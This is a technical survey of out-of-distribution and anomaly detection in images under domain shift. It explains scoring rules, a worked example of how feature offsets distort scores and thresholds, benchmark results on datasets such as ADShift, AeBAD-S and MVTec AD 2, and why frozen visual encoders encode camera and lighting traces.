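# Out-of-distribution detection under domain shift: why pretrained visual encoders remain vulnerable and how adaptation helps

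## Domain shift, new content, and how a detector scores an image

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model learned from. For images, a program usually gives each new picture a single score, and rejects the picture or hands it to a person if the score exceeds a threshold. Anomaly detection, a closely related task, is used in industrial inspection and medical diagnosis to find the rare pictures that look wrong.

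Most detectors of either kind rely on the assumption that images in deployment come from the same conditions as the training images, but often they don't. Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023), in *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, list new lighting, object poses and backgrounds among the natural causes of this shift. The training conditions are called the source domain, and the deployment conditions are called the target domain. When the two differ, an undamaged part under new lighting can get a score similar to a broken one's.

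### Two settings and two kinds of shift

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, describe anomaly detection as the task of discerning unusual samples in data. They use "normal" to mean "not anomalous", without reference to the Gaussian distribution. In the common one-class setting, the training set contains only normal images, and the detector has to treat large departures from them as anomalies. Labelled anomalies would turn the task into ordinary classification, but Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020), in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, point out that many anomalies of interest, such as a newly emerged disease, have no earlier examples to label. Researchers often build one-class tests from classification datasets by treating one class as normal and all the others as anomalous.

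Out-of-distribution detection mostly deals with a different setting, where there are many classes and every training image has a label. The detector has to catch images from outside the classifier's fixed list of categories. For a classifier of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives airplanes and birds as in-distribution examples and apples and mountains as out-of-distribution ones. Besides naming the classes, labels let training favour features that stay constant across a class while backgrounds vary. Unlabelled normal images don't provide this guidance, and Cao and colleagues warn that a one-class model may treat the background of its training domain as part of what is normal.

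An image can differ from the training data in two ways. In a semantic shift, it contains an object or a defect absent from training. In a domain shift, which much of the literature calls covariate shift, its appearance changes but its status as normal or anomalous stays the same. A pure domain shift changes $p(x)$, the distribution of images, but not $p(y \mid x)$, the distribution of labels given an image. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes, so an image can undergo both at once. For a system with no bicycle category, a bicycle is a semantic shift, a familiar object at night is a domain shift, and a bicycle at night is both.

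### The encoders

Modern detectors usually compare images by their features rather than their pixels. A network called an encoder turns each image, or each small patch of it, into a vector of several hundred numbers or more, and these numbers are the features. An encoder is frozen if its weights don't change after pretraining.

Four encoders recur in work on domain shift. The oldest, ResNet-50, is a convolutional network with 24 million parameters. The version that *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues, 2023) compares with newer encoders was trained to sort the 1.28 million labelled photographs of ImageNet into a thousand classes. CLIP, from OpenAI, joins an image encoder to a text encoder and was trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. DINOv2, built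 at Meta and described in *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023), was trained on 142 million curated images without labels or captions, by matching the outputs of two copies of a network on different crops and masked versions of the same picture. Its successor, described in *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), was enlarged to 7 billion parameters and distilled into smaller models, with an added step that stops patch features from degrading over long training. *UltraBench 2* (2026) puts DINOv3's training set at 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts.

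Siméoni and colleagues describe self-supervised encoders of this kind as robust to shifts in their input. That may be true for a classifier but not for a detector. A classifier built on the features still gives the correct label when a shift moves a feature vector, as long as the vector stays on the right side of the decision boundary. The same movement changes the score of a detector that measures distance.

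### Three scoring rules

Write $\phi(x)$ for the features of an image $x$, and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the normal training images. The simplest score is the distance to the nearest normal feature:

$$s_{\text{NN}}(x) = \min_{i} \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i) \rVert .$$

The vector inside the bars is the residual, the part of the image's features that the closest normal example does not account for. Bergman and colleagues use a close variant, the mean squared distance to the $k$ nearest normal features, on a frozen ImageNet ResNet with no further training. They report AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal image. On one-class CIFAR-10, their method averaged 92.5%, against 90.1% for the best competing method that trained on the normal images. About two neighbours worked best.

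Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied the idea to labelled classes. They scale every feature vector to length one and take the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, using $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. For these vectors, the squared distance equals $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so ranking images by the cosine similarity that Adaloglou and colleagues use gives the same order as ranking them by distance to the single nearest neighbour.

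Deep SVDD, the method of Ruff and colleagues, replaces the stored images with one point $c$, the centre of a hypersphere:

$$s_{\text{SVDD}}(x) = \lVert \phi(x; W^{*}) - c \rVert^2 .$$

Here the encoder is trained rather than frozen. Its optimal weights $W^{*}$ minimise the average squared distance of the normal images from $c$, plus a penalty on large weights, which pushes the network to extract what the normal images have in common. If the centre is free to move, or if the network has bias terms, the network can minimise this distance perfectly by mapping every image to $c$, which leaves a sphere of radius zero and a useless score. To prevent this, the method sets $c$ to the initial network's mean output on some training data, keeps it fixed during training, and omits the bias terms. A variant also learns a radius $R$ and counts images outside it as anomalies. The distance formula works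 equally well with a frozen encoder and $c$ set to the mean normal feature.

The third rule needs no normal images to compare with. In Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, write a prompt for each of $K$ known classes, "this is a photo of a" followed by the class name, and pass it through CLIP's text encoder. With $s_i(x)$ for the cosine similarity between the image and the $i$-th prompt,

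$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_{i} \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}} .$$

The temperature $\tau$ is 1 in most of their experiments. A high score means that the image fits one of the names, so an anomaly score is its negative. The score divides by the sum because an unknown image tends to have nearly the same similarity to every prompt, while a known image is more similar to one prompt than to the rest. The scores can be very close together. For a thousand classes, an image with cosine 0.30 to its best prompt and 0.20 to all the others scores about 0.0011, and an image equally similar to all of them scores 0.0010. Whether an image counts as "unknown" here depends on the list of names, not on what was in CLIP's pretraining data.

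All three rules need a threshold, which is usually set to accept 95% of a set of in-distribution images. Setting it this way requires such images even for MCM, whose score can be computed without them. If the images come from the source domain, the threshold used in deployment will reflect the source domain's conditions.

### What an offset does to the scores

For example, a detector might flag any image whose feature vector has a Euclidean distance of more than 2 from a centre. It correctly classifies a normal source image at distance 1 and a source anomaly at 2.5. A change in lighting then shifts every feature vector the encoder produces by 3 in the same direction, at right angles to the images' original deviations from the centre. By Pythagoras' theorem, the normal image is now at distance $\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.16$ and the anomaly at $\sqrt{2.5^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.91$.

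| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Normal image | 1.00 | 3.16 |
| Anomaly | 2.50 | 3.91 |
| Gap between them | 1.50 | 0.74 |

In the target domain, the anomaly still scores higher than the normal image, so if each score represents a whole group of images, AUROC on the target alone is 100%, the same as on the source. A paper that reported only this figure would show no damage from the shift. However, at the fixed threshold of 2, the detector flags every target image, so the false-alarm rate on normal target images is 100%.

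Pooling the domains gives a third result, an AUROC of 75%. A shifted normal image, at 3.16, outscores a source anomaly, at 2.5, so only three of the four pairs of a normal image and an anomaly are in the right order. If the source anomaly were the only anomaly in the pool, the AUROC would be 50%, no better than chance. The figure therefore depends on which domain the anomalies come from as well as on the detector. Cao and colleagues require every normal image to score below every anomaly across source and target together, which amounts to a pooled AUROC of 100%.

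A new threshold would fix this for a system that receives only target images, since a threshold of 3.5 separates 3.16 from 3.91. But the same threshold would accept the source anomaly, which scores 2.5, so no single threshold works for a system that handles both domains.

FPR95, the other common metric, hides the problem much as AUROC does. It is the share of out-of-distribution images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. Evaluators who compute it on target images choose the threshold from target scores, so in the example they would get a perfect 0% even though the threshold actually in use flags every image. Zhang and colleagues define FPR95 differently, and the two versions are not interchangeable. They count out-of-distribution images as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images flagged when the detector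 catches 95% of out-of-distribution images.

The halved gap matters when the offset varies from image to image, as real lighting does. In the source, a normal image would need an orthogonal offset of about 2.3 to score higher than an unshifted anomaly. In the target, where the anomaly already has an offset of 3, a normal image scores higher once its own offset exceeds 3.78, only 0.78 more than the other images have. (Squared distances, as in Deep SVDD, keep the gap at 5.25 in both domains, but they don't change the order of the images or the point at which it flips.) The example also assumes that the offset is at right angles to the anomaly's own deviation of 2.5. If the offset of 3 ran directly against that deviation, the anomaly would land 0.5 from the centre and pass as normal. Cao and colleagues describe both kinds of error, with normal images scoring high because their style changed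 and anomalies scoring low because they resemble the style or background of the training data.

### Tolerate the shift or flag it

So far, flagged normal images have counted as mistakes, but not everyone agrees that they are. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) reports that some studies treat all domain-shifted images as in-distribution, others treat them all as out-of-distribution, and more recent ones decide case by case, using their own definitions.

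Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argue in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that detectors should tolerate domain shift, because machine learning aims to generalise beyond its training data and a detector that rejects known content in a new style works against that aim. Their example is a model that identifies COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The training images come from one source. The test adds chest X-rays from other hospitals and machines, which the detector should accept, and bone X-rays and CT scans, which it should reject. In this kind of test, which they call full-spectrum evaluation, domain-shifted images of known classes count as in-distribution, so flagging one is an error.

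*Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (Techapanurak and Okatani, 2021) describes a case where the alarm is useful, an outdoor surveillance camera whose pictures deteriorate as it ages. The classes stay the same, but the classifier may have stopped working, and the operator wants to know in time to retrain it. Unlike the hospital, the operator needs an estimate of the classifier's accuracy on recent images, whatever distribution they come from, and can base it on many images at once instead of judging each one separately. The jump in distance from 1 to 3.16 in the worked example, a failure for the X-ray system, is useful evidence here, although it does not establish that the classifier has begun to make errors.

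The two aims require conflicting features. Tolerating domain shift requires features that ignore lighting and resolution, but Adaloglou and colleagues, following earlier work, describe the ideal representation for out-of-distribution detection as sensitive to them. A single threshold on a single score cannot satisfy both aims. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that none of seven detection algorithms could reject a large share of new classes without also rejecting a large share of domain-shifted images that the classifier had labelled correctly. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes characterising the type of shift instead of returning a yes or no, because the right response differs by type.

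Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, go further and argue that the common methods measure neither thing. Feature-based methods measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training set. Methods based on logits, a classifier's raw class scores, measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known label to assign. Neither quantity is the probability that the image comes from a different distribution, so these methods can miss new classes and can also flag images of known ones. The researchers trained a small network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped the cats', and a feature-distance score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Ordinary ImageNet photographs that contain several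 objects also make a classifier uncertain, and logit scores separated them from new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

This criticism applies mainly to classifiers trained only on the known classes, since their training doesn't require them to learn what a dog looks like if dogs aren't a known class. A large, general-purpose frozen encoder has fewer such gaps. To measure what remains, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that had examples of both known and unknown images, on the features of various encoders. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect on a hard set of new classes. They call this error irreducible for any feature-based method, which is too strong, since a non-linear oracle might do better. Their other finding is more relevant to domain shift. For the four ImageNet classifiers they examined, restricting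 the distance to the most informative feature directions raised AUROC by over 10 points on average, but the best directions for one set of unknown images made detection worse on others. The features contained the information needed for detection, but the distance measure obscured it by including irrelevant directions that nobody could identify from in-distribution data alone.

The offset of 3 lies along such an irrelevant direction, at least for a detector that should tolerate the new lighting. The same score of 3.16 may come from a sound part under a new lamp, with a deviation of 1 and an offset of 3, or from a badly damaged part under the old lamp, with no offset. If the direction of the offset were known, the detector could remove the offset and recover the original distances of 1 and 2.5. Source images taken under one lamp do not contain that direction, so it has to come from assumptions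 about how images vary or from the target domain.

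## How much accuracy detectors lose when the domain changes

In the worked example, every target image received the same offset, and AUROC on the target stayed at 100%. Real detectors often do worse, and on some benchmarks their AUROC on target images alone drops close to 50%, so the shift has changed the order of the scores as well as their level.

### Digits, drawings and corrupted photographs

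Cao and colleagues' 2023 benchmark, ADShift, turns four image collections into one-class tests. A detector trains on normal source images, then scores a source test set and one or more target test sets, with a separate AUROC for each.

Two of the collections come with ready-made domains. MNIST contains grey handwritten digits, and MNIST-M overlays digits with random coloured patches. One digit counts as normal and the other nine as anomalies. PACS has 9,991 photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and the detector trains on photographs of one kind of object. For the other two collections, the researchers altered the test images by changing the brightness or contrast, blurring them, or adding noise. They used severity level 3 out of 5 on MVTec AD, which covers 15 categories of industrial products and textures, and level 5 on CIFAR-10.

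RD4AD, published in 2022, was among the strongest detectors of its time. It passes an image through a frozen encoder, compresses the features in a narrow bottleneck, and uses a decoder trained only on normal images to reconstruct them. The features the decoder fails to reconstruct form the residual.

| Training images | Source AUROC (%) | Target AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 98.9 | coloured digits 58.1 |
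| PACS photographs | 81.5 | art 61.1, cartoons 60.3, sketches 55.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.6 | brightness 75.9, blur 66.7, contrast 65.3, noise 58.8 |
| MVTec AD | 98.6 | blur 98.9, brightness 96.5, contrast 94.1, noise 90.1 |

The other three detectors in the study did no better on the coloured digits. All four scored at least 97.5% on grey digits but only between 49.9% (Deep SVDD) and 58.1% on coloured ones. A normal "3" covered in coloured patches probably differs more from the training images than a plain grey "8" does, so a score that counts every difference mostly reflects the patches. Some of the PACS figures mean little, however. Even before any shift, Deep SVDD scored 40.9% on photographs, which is worse than chance.

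RD4AD's losses on MVTec AD were small because the corruption was mild. When the researchers raised the contrast change to levels 4 and 5, the AUROC of RD4AD and two of its variants fell by about 30–35%. The difference between the CIFAR-10 and MVTec AD rows is therefore partly due to how severe the corruptions were.

Newer encoders do not remove the problem. In *NFAD*, Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) applied the same four corruptions to VisA, a dataset of 12 kinds of object, using a detector that rebuilds the features of a frozen DINOv3. It scored 98.8% on clean images. Under the contrast change, it scored 91.9%, 85.1% and 71.0% at levels 1, 2 and 3. At level 3 of the other corruptions, it scored 80.6% with noise, 86.2% with altered brightness and 94.7% with blur. RD4AD lost only 4.5 points on MVTec AD under the same level of contrast change. The two tests differ in objects and image resolution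 as well as encoder, so they do not show that DINOv3 is more fragile, but they do show that the same severity level can reduce accuracy by very different amounts.

Corrupting images in software isolates the cause of the accuracy loss, because the objects, defects and framing stay exactly the same. However, it does not fully reproduce a real domain change. A new lamp in a factory, for example, also moves shadows and reflections, which a contrast filter cannot do.

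### Engine blades from new angles

In *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) collected photographs under conditions that really changed. Inspectors examine the blades inside an aircraft engine with a camera pushed through a borehole, and the position of the hole determines the angle and the light. Nobody knows either before the engine arrives. The researchers' dataset, AeBAD-S, imitates these inspections with single blades, some from real engines and some full-size replicas.

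The training set has 521 images of sound blades, taken from a range of camera positions against black, grey and blue backgrounds. The test set has 1,639 images, of which 1,149 show a defect, such as a groove in the edge, a missing piece or damage from hot gas. It has four parts:

| Part of the test set | Normal images | Defective images |
|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | 230 | 459 |
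| New background | 93 | 212 |
| New lighting | 75 | 198 |
| New view, from positions that mirror the training ones | 92 | 280 |

Existing detectors made two kinds of mistake on these images. PatchCore, which compares each new patch with the nearest match among stored features of normal images, and RD4AD both marked sound areas as defective. Both score an image by the highest value in its map of anomaly scores, so a single misjudged area is enough to reject a good blade. Detectors trained on artificial defects tended to miss small real defects. The blades are not aligned, so many of the artificial defects landed on the background during training, where they were too easy to spot.

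Detectors still lose accuracy when the domain changes, despite three years of progress on standard benchmarks. The following scores come from *NFAD*, which proposes its own correction for domain shift.

| Detector | Year | MVTec AD, AUROC (%) | AeBAD-S, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RD4AD | 2022 | 98.6 | 81.1 |
| PatchCore | 2022 | 99.1 | 68.5 |
| MMR | 2023 | 98.4 | 84.6 |
| MambaAD | 2024 | 98.7 | 77.9 |
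| Dinomaly | 2025 | 99.7 | 80.3 |
| RAD | 2026 | 99.6 | 74.8 |

RAD needs no training. It compares the DINOv3 features of a test image with those of stored normal images at several levels of detail. It beats RD4AD by one point on MVTec AD but trails it by more than six points on AeBAD-S. MMR, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues designed for shifted conditions, scores lowest of the six detectors on MVTec AD and highest on AeBAD-S. The six MVTec AD scores are within 1.3 points of each other, too close to predict how the detectors will perform on AeBAD-S.

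(RAD is also the name of an unrelated dataset from 2024. Han, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, use it as a test without deliberate domain shift, and their "RAD" column holds results on that dataset, not results of the retrieval method.)

Accuracy depends heavily on the encoder. Cao, Nghiem and colleagues ran one reconstruction detector on eight frozen encoders, with no correction for the shift. It scored 86.7% with DINOv3, 80.0% with the original DINO and 72.5% with CLIP. It scored 63.0% with DINOv2 and 85.1% with a version of DINOv2 that has registers, which are extra input tokens that do not correspond to any part of the image. The other three encoders scored between 55% and 59%. The researchers used the same settings for all eight, so some encoders may have done badly because the settings didn't suit them. The encoder is not the only factor, because RAD also uses DINOv3 but scores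 12 points lower than this detector.

### New lighting in the factory

*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor to MVTec AD. The new dataset has eight new scenarios and more than 8,000 high-resolution images, according to *Datasets For Your Research*, a page from MVTec, the machine-vision company behind both datasets. *SuperAD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes what makes the dataset hard. Glass vials refract light, sheet metal reflects it, and walnuts and wall plugs lie in heaps and hide one another. Some plastic fragments among the rice take up less than 0.1% of the image. Each scene also appears under at least four lighting conditions, including underexposure, overexposure and extra light sources.

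One test set is public, and two more have hidden labels, so researchers submit their results to MVTec's evaluation server for scoring. One hidden set has regular lighting and the other mixes lighting conditions, so the difference between their scores directly measures the accuracy lost when lighting changes. The F1 scores below measure how well a detector marks defective pixels, combining the share of marked pixels that are defective with the share of defective pixels that are marked. Heckler-Kram and colleagues published these baselines, and *SuperAD* reproduces them.

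| Detector | F1, regular lighting (%) | F1, mixed lighting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSFlow | 21.8 | 9.0 |
| RD+ | 19.2 | 16.7 |
| RD4AD | 18.1 | 16.7 |
| SimpleNet | 17.7 | 8.7 |
| EfficientAD | 15.4 | 8.0 |
| DSR | 10.9 | 9.5 |
| PatchCore | 3.7 | 3.4 |

MSFlow, the best detector under regular lighting, lost 59% of its score when the lighting varied. SimpleNet and EfficientAD lost about half of theirs, and RD4AD lost 8%. These are averages, and some detectors failed almost completely on individual categories. On rice, for example, MSFlow fell from 19.1% to 1.8% and EfficientAD from 15.0% to 0.5%.

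The results are similar on a second measure, AU-PRO. It is the average share of each defect that a detector covers as its threshold loosens, up to a limit on the share of normal pixels flagged by mistake. With a 5% limit and 512 by 512 pixel images, EfficientAD's score fell from 40.0% to 25.3% and PatchCore's from 41.9% to 35.8%.

MVTec's *Advancing Anomaly Detection* announced the dataset as the basis of the "Adapt & Detect" track of the 2025 Visual Anomaly and Novelty Detection (VAND) challenge, held at the computer-vision conference CVPR. *SuperAD*, an entry in this track, keeps DINOv2 features from 16 normal images per category, chosen to be as varied as possible, and matches each part of a test image against them without any training. On the challenge server, its pixel F1 was 47.2% under regular lighting and 42.5% under mixed lighting, and its AU-PRO fell from 60.5% to 58.4%. But its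 F1 for whole images rose from 70.2% to 74.4%.

These scores are much higher than the baselines', and the loss is modest. But the team chose the F1 threshold that maximised the score on the public test set, which has labelled defects and several kinds of lighting, so the small drop in F1 was not quite achieved without adaptation. AU-PRO does not depend on a single threshold, so its two-point drop is better evidence that the features still work under the new lighting.

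### Why two datasets make a poor comparison

Han and colleagues point out that the gap between a detector's score on MVTec AD and its score on a dataset with shifted images reflects differences in product categories, defects, image geometry and overall difficulty, as well as the shift itself.

In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) retrained INP-Former, a 2025 detector that uses a frozen DINOv2. For each test image, the detector summarises the main normal patterns in six vectors, called prototypes, and uses them to rebuild the features. Its AUROC was 99.7% on MVTec AD and 63.4% on the public test set of MVTec AD 2, a gap of 36 points. It scored only 68.2% on the MVTec AD 2 images with regular lighting, so more than 31 of the 36 points were lost without any change in lighting.

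The changes in lighting had smaller effects. Compared with regular lighting, overexposure raised AUROC by 1.1 points and underexposure lowered it by 4.0. Three other lighting changes lowered it by between 0.2 and 2.5 points. These differences are hard to tell from noise because each category has only 15 defective images and 4 to 12 normal ones per condition. With eight normal images, the standard error of an AUROC near 68% is about 11 points, or about 4 for an average over eight categories. The differences should be somewhat less noisy than that because the same scenes recur under each light, but the researchers trained each model only once.

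The losses in locating defects are clearer. AU-PRO with the 5% limit was 32.8% under regular lighting. Underexposure lowered it by 4.7 points, and the three further changes lowered it by 3.4 to 9.3 points. On the hidden test sets, the detector lost less with one prototype than with the default six, falling from 37.1% to 34.0% instead of from 34.5% to 28.5%. INP-Former takes its prototypes from the test image itself, so they reflect the same lighting, which may be why it copes better than MSFlow or EfficientAD.

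The overall score of 63.4% is also about three points below the average of the scores for the separate lighting conditions. Pooling the conditions would cause this gap if lighting raised or lowered all of an image's scores together, as the offset did in the worked example, but part of the gap may come from categories that are missing from some conditions.

AeBAD-S requires the same caution, because its unaligned blades of varying size are harder than MVTec AD even without a shift. Even the corrected detector in *NFAD*, which scores 99.0% on MVTec AD, reaches only 90.6% on the unshifted part of AeBAD-S. It scores 95.6% on the part with new backgrounds, so the four parts of AeBAD-S also differ in difficulty. Comparing these parts still isolates the effect of the shift better than comparing datasets, though not perfectly.

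Measurements of the residuals help explain the loss of accuracy. Before applying their correction, Cao, Nghiem and colleagues measured the typical size of the residual in normal patches and how many times larger it was in defective patches. The defect column below is the product of these two numbers.

| Part of AeBAD-S | Normal patches | Defective patches | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions | 0.426 | 0.90 | 2.11 |
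| New background | 0.526 | 0.97 | 1.85 |
| New lighting | 0.511 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| New view | 0.467 | 0.89 | 1.91 |

A new background made normal residuals 23% larger and defect residuals only 8% larger. New lighting made them 20% and 5% larger, respectively. The worked example showed the same pattern, because an offset at right angles lengthens a short residual proportionally more than a long one. The real shifts are far milder than the one in the example, which tripled the normal distance, but they still bring normal patches closer to defective ones.

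Published baselines also disagree, which adds uncertainty. For PatchCore on AeBAD-S, Han and colleagues quote an AUROC of 71.0% from earlier work but obtain 64.1% in their own run, while *NFAD* reports 68.5%. The 64.1% may be low partly because Han and colleagues set aside eight normal images from each part of the test set for their correction and score only the rest. The spread of almost seven points is about three times the 2.2 points that PatchCore gains from the correction on this dataset. A gain of that size is informative only if the same researchers run the detector with and without the correction on the same images, as Han and colleagues did.

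Han and colleagues report that PatchCore's AU-PRO falls from 92.7% on MVTec AD to 53.8% on MVTec AD 2, with a false-positive limit of 30%. *SuperAD* reports the same 53.8% but gives the limit as 5%. The 30% limit is probably right, since Liang and Osorio Rivera list baseline PatchCore scores between 26% and 42% with the 5% limit.

### What happens to the threshold

The number of good parts a factory will throw away depends on the threshold, and none of these rankings determines it. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, shows that rankings and the number of discarded good parts are only loosely related even when the domain stays the same.

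Deng used photographs of production defects taken with three different optical set-ups. For each set-up, he set the threshold at the 142nd lowest score among 150 normal images. If future normal images are independent and come from the same distribution, this rule keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 10% with at least 95% confidence, whatever the shape of the distribution. On 200 other normal images per set-up, false alarms averaged between 4.8% and 6.8%, within the intended limit. The share of defects caught was much less predictable. With one set-up, a detector using DINOv2 features had an AUROC of 97.4% but caught only 70.7% of the small point defects on average. That share ranged from 45.5% to 87.9% depending on which normal images were used for the reference set and the threshold, while AUROC varied by about 0.6 points.

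Stricter false-alarm targets require more images. The most cautious threshold available from $n$ normal images is their highest score. Its false-alarm rate exceeds 1% if none of the images falls in the top 1% of the distribution of normal-image scores, which happens with probability $0.99^n$. Bringing this probability below 5% requires at least 299 images.

Deng states that the guarantee ends when the domain changes, though his experiments include no shifted images. If the scores of normal images follow a bell curve and the threshold allows 1% false alarms, new lighting that raises every score by one standard deviation would increase the false alarm rate to 9%, and a rise of two standard deviations would increase it to 37%. Collecting more source images doesn't help, because it only estimates the source threshold more precisely. A shift that lowers the scores is harder to notice, because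 it leads to missed defects rather than false alarms.

A threshold can be badly placed even when the lighting hasn't changed. On MVTec AD 2, PatchCore's AU-PRO is close to EfficientAD's, but its pixel F1 under regular lighting is 3.7%, compared with 15.4% for EfficientAD. AU-PRO is calculated over many thresholds and F1 at only one, so PatchCore's anomaly maps probably contained information that was lost when its threshold was applied.

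Deng advises operators to consider recalibrating after a change of camera, lighting, tooling or material, using normal images from the new conditions. Collecting enough of these images can be difficult. Han and colleagues' correction needs at most eight, but by Deng's formula, eight images are too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 31% with 95% confidence.

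## Why features from a frozen encoder react to the domain

The features of a frozen encoder carry information about the camera and the light as well as the object. A distance score adds up differences in every feature direction, including directions that only the camera or the light affects. Normal images from a single domain can't correct this, because they contain no examples of harmless changes in camera or light.

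### What the features record about the camera

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether the features of 47 frozen encoders reveal how an image was processed, including changes too slight for people to see. They saved ImageNet photographs at six levels of JPEG compression and trained a linear classifier to recover the level from the features alone. With encoders trained on pairs of images and text, such as CLIP, accuracy could exceed 80%, compared with 17% for guessing. Accuracy could also exceed 80% for levels of sharpening and resizing.

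The features also contain information about the camera. In one test, 95% of each Flickr photograph was masked to hide its subject. A classifier could still identify the camera's manufacturer from the features of any encoder in CLIP's group more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

These traces affect which images are nearest neighbours. For unmasked Flickr photographs, 70% of an image's ten nearest neighbours in CLIP's feature space were taken with the same type of camera (smartphone or other), compared with 54% in DINOv2's. An even mix would give 50%. The researchers also photographed 730 scenes twice, once with a modern phone and once with an older digital camera, and used each picture as a query to find its twin. Some encoders almost always found the twin when the other candidates came from the twin's type of camera, but their success rates could drop below 85% when the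 other candidates came from the query's type.

Classification tests can miss this problem. When the researchers processed all the training images one way and the test images another, a nearest-neighbour classifier lost little accuracy, probably because the distances to all the training images changed together and the closest one usually still had the right label. Such a change in distances would still have altered a one-class detector's score.

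Self-supervised encoders had the weakest traces of image processing. Ramos and colleagues suspect this is due to augmentation, which randomly alters colours and crops during training. They trained a CLIP-type model with and without strong augmentation, and the augmented version retained less information about processing. They can't confirm this cause for the released encoders, which are expensive to retrain and often rely on private data.

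### The cost of irrelevant directions

Irrelevant directions hurt detection even when the domain stays the same. Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, analyse a simple case in which normal features follow a standard bell curve in each of $d$ independent directions. Anomalies differ only by a shift of $\Delta$ in one direction. The detector flags an image when its squared distance from the centre exceeds a threshold set $y$ standard deviations above the normal average. For large $d$,

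$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \approx \frac{\Delta^2 e^{-y^2/2}}{\sqrt{4\pi d}},$$

where TPR is the share of anomalies flagged and FPR the share of normal images flagged. The anomaly adds $\Delta^2$ to the average score however many directions there are, while the random spread of normal scores grows with $\sqrt{d}$.

With $\Delta = 3$ and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector catches 85% of anomalies if it measures only the relevant direction. If it measures all 768 directions of a feature vector from a mid-sized vision transformer, it catches about 8%. Real features are correlated, so they behave as if they had far fewer independent directions, and real detectors do much better.

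A domain shift makes detection worse because the score in this model depends only on distance from the centre. If new lighting moves normal images by 3 in some other direction, the detector flags them exactly as often as it flags the anomalies.

Reiss and colleagues also compared two ways of scoring the same real features: a nearest-neighbour distance and a linear classifier trained with examples of anomalies. The classifier did better because it could give more weight to the relevant directions. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) concludes that a detector should use the smallest set of attributes that includes the anomalous one. This is hard to follow because nobody knows in advance which attribute will be anomalous.

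### Core features and style features

*Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem in terms of cause and effect. It divides an image into $X_a$, the features that determine whether the image is anomalous, and $X_e$, its style. The environment $E$, such as a hospital or a camera, affects only the style. Ideally, the encoder's output $Z$ would preserve the information in $X_a$ and stay the same if someone changed only the environment or the style.

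The paper illustrates this with points $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$. A point is normal if $x_1 = x_2$, with both between 0 and 1, and $x_3$ represents the environment. Every training point is normal and has $x_3 = 0$. An encoder that outputs only $x_1$ ignores the environment but misses anomalies, since it maps the normal point $(1, 1, 1)$ and the anomaly $(1, 2, 1)$ to the same number. An encoder that outputs $(x_1, x_2)$ separates these two points and ignores the environment, as the detector needs. An encoder that outputs all three numbers also separates them, but it reacts to the environment.

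A general-purpose frozen encoder is most like the third encoder. There, a normal point in a new environment, $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$, is at distance 1 from its nearest training point, while the anomaly $(0.4, 0.6, 0)$ is only 0.14 away, so the normal point gets a score about seven times as high. Every training point satisfies both $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_3 = 0$, so the training data give no indication that only the first condition matters.

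*A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar causal model, with "core" features in place of $X_a$, and adds a hidden factor that influences both the environment and the content. For example, a hospital that specialises in cancer might see more tumours and also use its own stain. The stain would then predict tumours without causing them, and a detector could learn to rely on it.

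Carvalho and colleagues prove that if features are invariant in their sense, normal images must have the same distribution of features in every environment. Their training method penalises differences between these distributions, so it requires normal images from at least two labelled environments. In one experiment with tissue images from five hospitals, they trained on images from two or three hospitals. Matching the distributions is not sufficient, however, because an encoder that gives every image the same output also matches them.

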